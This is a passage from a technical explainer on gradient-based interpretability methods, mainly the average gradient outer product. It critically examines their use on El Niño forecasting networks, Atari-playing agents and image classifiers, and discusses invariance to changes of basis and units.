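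For a photograph with 150,528 values, M would have about 23 billion entries. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) uses only the diagonal, which holds one average squared slope per pixel. Used as a single map for all images, the diagonal overlapped the correct regions seven times as well as Integrated Gradients on multiplicative tasks, where Integrated Gradients did worse than chance. But using only the diagonal returns to the pixel basis. The diagonal is (1, 1) for both the edge detector and the brightness meter x₁ + x₂, whose matrices differ only in their off-diagonal entries.

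*AGOP-IxG* (2026), also by Katakam, keeps those entries. It multiplies an input's gradient by the part of M that belongs to the leading directions, then by the input. At (3, 2), the edge detector's scores become 6 and −4 instead of 3 and −2, so they no longer add up to the output.

### Forecasting El Niño in a simulated ocean

The full matrix is practical for smaller inputs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) applies it to networks that forecast El Niño, an irregular warming of the eastern tropical Pacific, and La Niña, its cold counterpart.

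The data came from 12,000 simulated years of the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified model of the tropical Pacific and the air above it. Each input describes the ocean at one moment by its surface temperature, two components of its currents and the depth of the thermocline, the boundary between warm upper water and cold deep water. These four values at each point of a 20 by 27 grid, plus two numbers for the time of year, give 2,162 numbers per input. Hui and colleagues standardised each number by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

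They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the first 10,000 years to predict the Niño-3 index, the temperature anomaly of the eastern equatorial Pacific. All three explained more than 95% of the index's variation in predictions made ten months ahead.

The explanation for an ocean state x is not the leading eigenvector, which would be the same for every forecast. It is

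e(x) = M^½(x − μ), scaled to length one

where μ is the average state. If vₖ are the eigenvectors of M and λₖ their eigenvalues, then

M^½(x − μ) = Σ √λₖ (vₖ · (x − μ)) vₖ

The program measures how much of each direction the state contains and weights that amount by the network's typical slope along that direction. Computing M and its eigenvectors took about 188 seconds for the convolutional network. Each explanation then took 0.005 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

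This calculation removes the sign of the slopes, so a model and its negative have the same M and get the same explanation. A positive value on the map therefore doesn't mean that part of the ocean raised the forecast.

For the strongest El Niño in the test data, which reached 4.45°C, the convolutional network's ten-month map showed a deeper thermocline along the equator and a shallower one in the southeastern Pacific. The equatorial part agrees with an established theory that warm water builds up along the equator before an El Niño. Hui and colleagues treat the southeastern part as a hypothesis because it may be peculiar to the Zebiak–Cane model. In the simulated ocean, the equatorial anomaly had the expected sign before 19 of the 20 strongest warm events, and the southeastern anomaly did before all 20. One month ahead, surface temperature made up 89.4% of the pattern (by squared entries),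 so the network seemed to switch from relying on water below the surface to relying on warmth already at the surface.

The map for a strong La Niña was almost the reverse, with a similarity of −0.959 between the two thermocline patterns, where −1 is an exact reversal. This is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because the formula multiplies the anomaly by a fixed matrix. Opposite ocean states therefore always get opposite explanations, even if the network processes warm and cold events quite differently.

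### A share of the output or a direction of change

Hui and colleagues argue that coordinate-wise attributions are answers to a different question from the one a scientist would ask. For the edge detector at (1, −1), with a zero baseline, the output is 2 and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1). These scores are correct as shares of the output, since each pixel contributes 1, but they are useless as a direction of change, because adding the same amount to both pixels leaves the output at 2. The AGOP explanation is (1, −1), scaled to length one.

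The pixel basis is partly at fault. If the features are instead the sum and difference of the pixels, Integrated Gradients gives them 0 and 2, and this vector does point along the difference. The AGOP explanation doesn't require choosing a basis here, but it lacks completeness, because its entries describe a pattern and can't be added up to account for the output.

To compare methods, Hui and colleagues scaled every explanation to length one and treated it as a direction. Sensitivity is the slope of the forecast along that direction, divided by the steepest slope available. For attribution, they kept only the part of the ocean's anomaly that lies along the direction and checked how much of the forecast it reproduced. Robustness is the similarity to explanations of nearby states, and coherence measures how smooth the pattern is across the grid. The best possible score is always 1. These are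 the results for the convolutional network, ten months before the extreme El Niño:

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP have low attribution scores because the test treats their shares as directions, which they were never designed to be. A more serious problem is that the table has no row for the ocean's anomaly itself. Used as an explanation, the anomaly would score exactly 1 on attribution for any network, because projecting it onto itself leaves it unchanged. It would probably also be smooth and similar for nearby states, so only the sensitivity score would show that it is unrelated to the network. The AGOP explanation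 is a reweighted copy of the anomaly, so this resemblance may account for some of its high scores.

AGOP's sensitivity was 0.36, while a random direction among 2,162 inputs would score about 0.02, so the network does influence the result. But for the vision transformer, AGOP had the lowest sensitivity of the four methods, at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for Integrated Gradients and 0.52 for Gradient SHAP.

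Coherence measures how readable a map is more than how faithful it is to the network. The transformer's map had visible seams, apparently because the network splits the ocean into patches, and the map scored only 0.34 for coherence. If the network does treat neighbouring patches differently, a smoother map would be less accurate.

Hui and colleagues also tested the patterns on the simulated ocean. They nudged it over three months until it contained as much of the El Niño pattern as the extreme event had, then let it run for ten months. From ten ordinary starting points, nine runs ended between 4.33°C and 4.59°C, and the tenth at 3.16°C. The La Niña pattern produced cooling of 1.46°C to 1.86°C in the nine runs they completed, less than the original event's 2.14°C. On average, AGOP produced more warming than the other directions they tried. For cooling, it did about as well as the plain gradient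 and the average state before strong La Niñas, which requires no network. The experiment is good evidence that the patterns matter in the simulated ocean, but only indirect evidence about what the network used.

### Rotating the coordinates and changing the units

Hui and colleagues point out that the AGOP explanation doesn't change when the coordinate axes are rotated. A rotation transforms gradients and input changes in the same way, so the leading direction describes the same change to the image before and after the rotation.

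Changing the units breaks this agreement. Suppose we measure x₁ in units ten times smaller, so that z₁ = 10x₁. The edge detector becomes z₁/10 − x₂, with a gradient of (0.1, −1), and M has rows (0.01, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). Its leading direction is (0.1, −1). Converting this back to the original units divides the first entry by ten again, giving (0.01, −1). The model is the same, but the direction now lies almost entirely along the second pixel.

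Gradient times input has the opposite strengths, because its scores survive a change of units but not a rotation.

Multiplying the gradient by the data's covariance matrix, Σ, removes the dependence on units. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the original pixels are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, z₁ has a variance of 100. The product is (100 × 0.1, −1) = (10, −1), which converts back to (1, −1). The same works for any new features z = Wx with an invertible W, because the gradient becomes W⁻ᵀg, the covariance becomes WΣWᵀ and

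(WΣWᵀ)(W⁻ᵀg) = WΣg

The drawback of multiplying the gradient by the covariance is that the explanation then depends on the data. Suppose the two pixels have a correlation of 0.6, and the model is g = x₁, which ignores the second pixel. The covariance times the gradient is (1, 0.6), so the ignored pixel appears in the explanation. This is an accurate description of what usually happens when the output rises, but a wrong description of what the model uses.

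Standardising each input, as Hui and colleagues did, also removes arbitrary units, but the result depends on which features are standardised. For the same model and data, standardising the pixels gives the direction (1, 0), while standardising their sum and difference and then converting back to pixels gives (1, 0.6). The features can be rotated freely only after someone has chosen which ones to standardise.

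The covariance Σ also affected the steering experiments, because Hui and colleagues favoured nudges that resembled the ocean's normal variations. In a simple linear system, the nudge that best fits this preference while adding a given amount of pattern e is a multiple of Σe rather than e itself. Some of the warming may therefore have come from changes that normally accompany the pattern.

### A sensitivity-weighted relative of principal component analysis

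Jacob Hilton combined the covariance and the gradients in a 2024 note on basis-invariant attribution. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes the method and applies it to a game-playing agent.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions that best reconstruct the data, whether or not a model responds to them. Hilton's method counts a reconstruction error only to the extent that it would change the output. It looks for a projection P, a matrix that keeps at most k directions and discards the rest, that minimises

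Tr((I − P) Σ (I − P)ᵀ Γ)

Here Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), I is the identity matrix, and Γ is the same average of gradient products as M. The expression equals the average of (g · r)², where r is the discarded part of one input and g is the gradient at another, independently drawn input. It therefore estimates how much the output would change if the discarded part were missing. Replacing Γ with I weights every error equally, which makes the method ordinary PCA.

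Any invertible linear change of the features, such as a change of units, leaves g · r unchanged, so the best projection describes the same directions in every basis. When Σ and Γ are both invertible, these directions are the leading eigenvectors of ΣΓ. *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* is about what could still have meaning under any reversible change, including nonlinear ones such as a switch to polar coordinates. Hilton's directions would not stay the same under a nonlinear change like that.

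The covariance is useful for Atari screens because many pixels never change. A network might have a large gradient with respect to a corner pixel that is always black, and AGOP could rank that pixel first. Hilton's method gives that pixel zero weight because its variance is zero.

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, teaches itself skills such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. One of its networks learns functions of the screen that change slowly during play, and the agent practises raising and lowering them. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the agent can only move up or down. Hilton's method showed that the slowest function tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. When the researchers also trained the network to predict the agent's own actions, the saliency map showed only the agent's vertical position.

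In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked rooms and traps, the maps highlighted keys, doors, skulls and laser gates. Lintunen and Machado suggest that the network tracks features that mark progress between regions of the game. That is plausible, but the maps could also highlight these objects because they appear, move or disappear. A wall that never changes has no variance, so it can't appear on the map even if the network relies on it. The Freeway comparison is more convincing because cars move on the screen for both networks, but only one network's map highlights them.

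### Relevant subspaces inside a network

The same idea works on a layer's activations. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, start from the activations a and a vector c that measures how the output responds to them. With gradient times input, c is the gradient. A direction u of length one then has the relevance

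R = (u · a)(u · c)

A direction scores highly only if the image activates it and the output responds to it. Principal relevant component analysis finds the direction with the highest average relevance over many images of a class, which is the leading eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the whole layer into several groups of directions at right angles to each other. Each group has its own heatmap, and the groups' relevance adds up to the original total. For a picture that a network labelled "basketball", four groups corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

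Chormai and colleagues tested both methods by removing image patches in order of their scores, so a lower result is better. For one VGG16 network explained with LRP, the result was 5.36 for a single relevant direction, 5.97 for the whole layer, 7.92 for the first PCA direction and 9.28 for a random direction. In four of the six settings, however, the single relevant direction did slightly worse than the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that a relevant direction can do better because it leaves out evidence against the class, which can hide weaker evidence in its favour.

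A small example supports this and shows a drawback. Suppose a layer has activations (10, 1) and the output equals the second activation, so c = (0, 1). For this single image, the most relevant direction is about (0.67, 0.74), which gives a large weight to the first neuron even though the output doesn't depend on it. This direction has a relevance of 5.5 and the rest of the layer has −4.5, which add up to the output of 1.

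Splitting the same VGG16 layer into four groups lowered the score from 5.97 to 2.81. Four random groups lowered it to 4.07, so about 60% of the improvement came simply from splitting the explanation. Groups chosen from the activations alone, without c, scored 3.20. Using the network's response therefore helped, but by less than the full drop from 5.97 to 2.81.

The choice of units is a bigger problem inside a network than at its input. In many networks, dividing a neuron's activation by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change any output. In the small example, this rescaling changes the activations to (1, 1) and shifts the most relevant direction to about (0.38, 0.92), with a relevance of 1.2 instead of 5.5.

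Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows how much such rescaling can matter. Two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but ranking their attention heads by gradient size to choose which to remove selected different heads in each. After the removal, one version was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%. Kim measured gradients with respect to the weights, but notes that activation gradients can change in the same way. Gradients with respect to the input do not change, so the El Niño maps avoid this problem.

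### Patterns without names and averages over many inputs

Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that the principal components of activations in the image network AlexNet were significantly more interpretable than its neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) computes directions from the gradients between layers as well as activations, and orders them by their effect on the next layer. The method worked on toy models but brought little improvement on small language models.

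A direction can follow the model closely and still be hard to read. The El Niño maps are readable largely because they show an ocean, and because oceanographers already had a theory about warm water along the equator. Currents made up 54.5% of the ten-month El Niño pattern, but their similarity to the average currents before strong events was only 0.33. Hui and colleagues interpret these currents as changes the network is sensitive to, not as typical signs of a coming El Niño. Such a pattern has no familiar name, and a reader who looked only at the thermocline would miss more than half of the explanation.

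Averaging over many inputs can also hide which features mattered for a particular one. For example, suppose a forecasting model outputs x₁ in winter and x₂ in summer. Over a whole year, M has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the AGOP explanation for the state (3, 2) points along (3, 2) in both seasons. But in winter the second input has no effect on the output, which the plain gradient, (1, 0), correctly reflects.

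Lintunen and Machado reduced this problem in Montezuma's Revenge by computing separate maps for each room. Hui and colleagues averaged over all seasons and over both calm and extreme states, although their networks receive the time of year as an input. A separate matrix for each season would be a useful check. Averaging over too few states, however, brings back the noise that averaging was meant to remove. With only one state, the AGOP explanation is the local gradient, possibly with its sign reversed.
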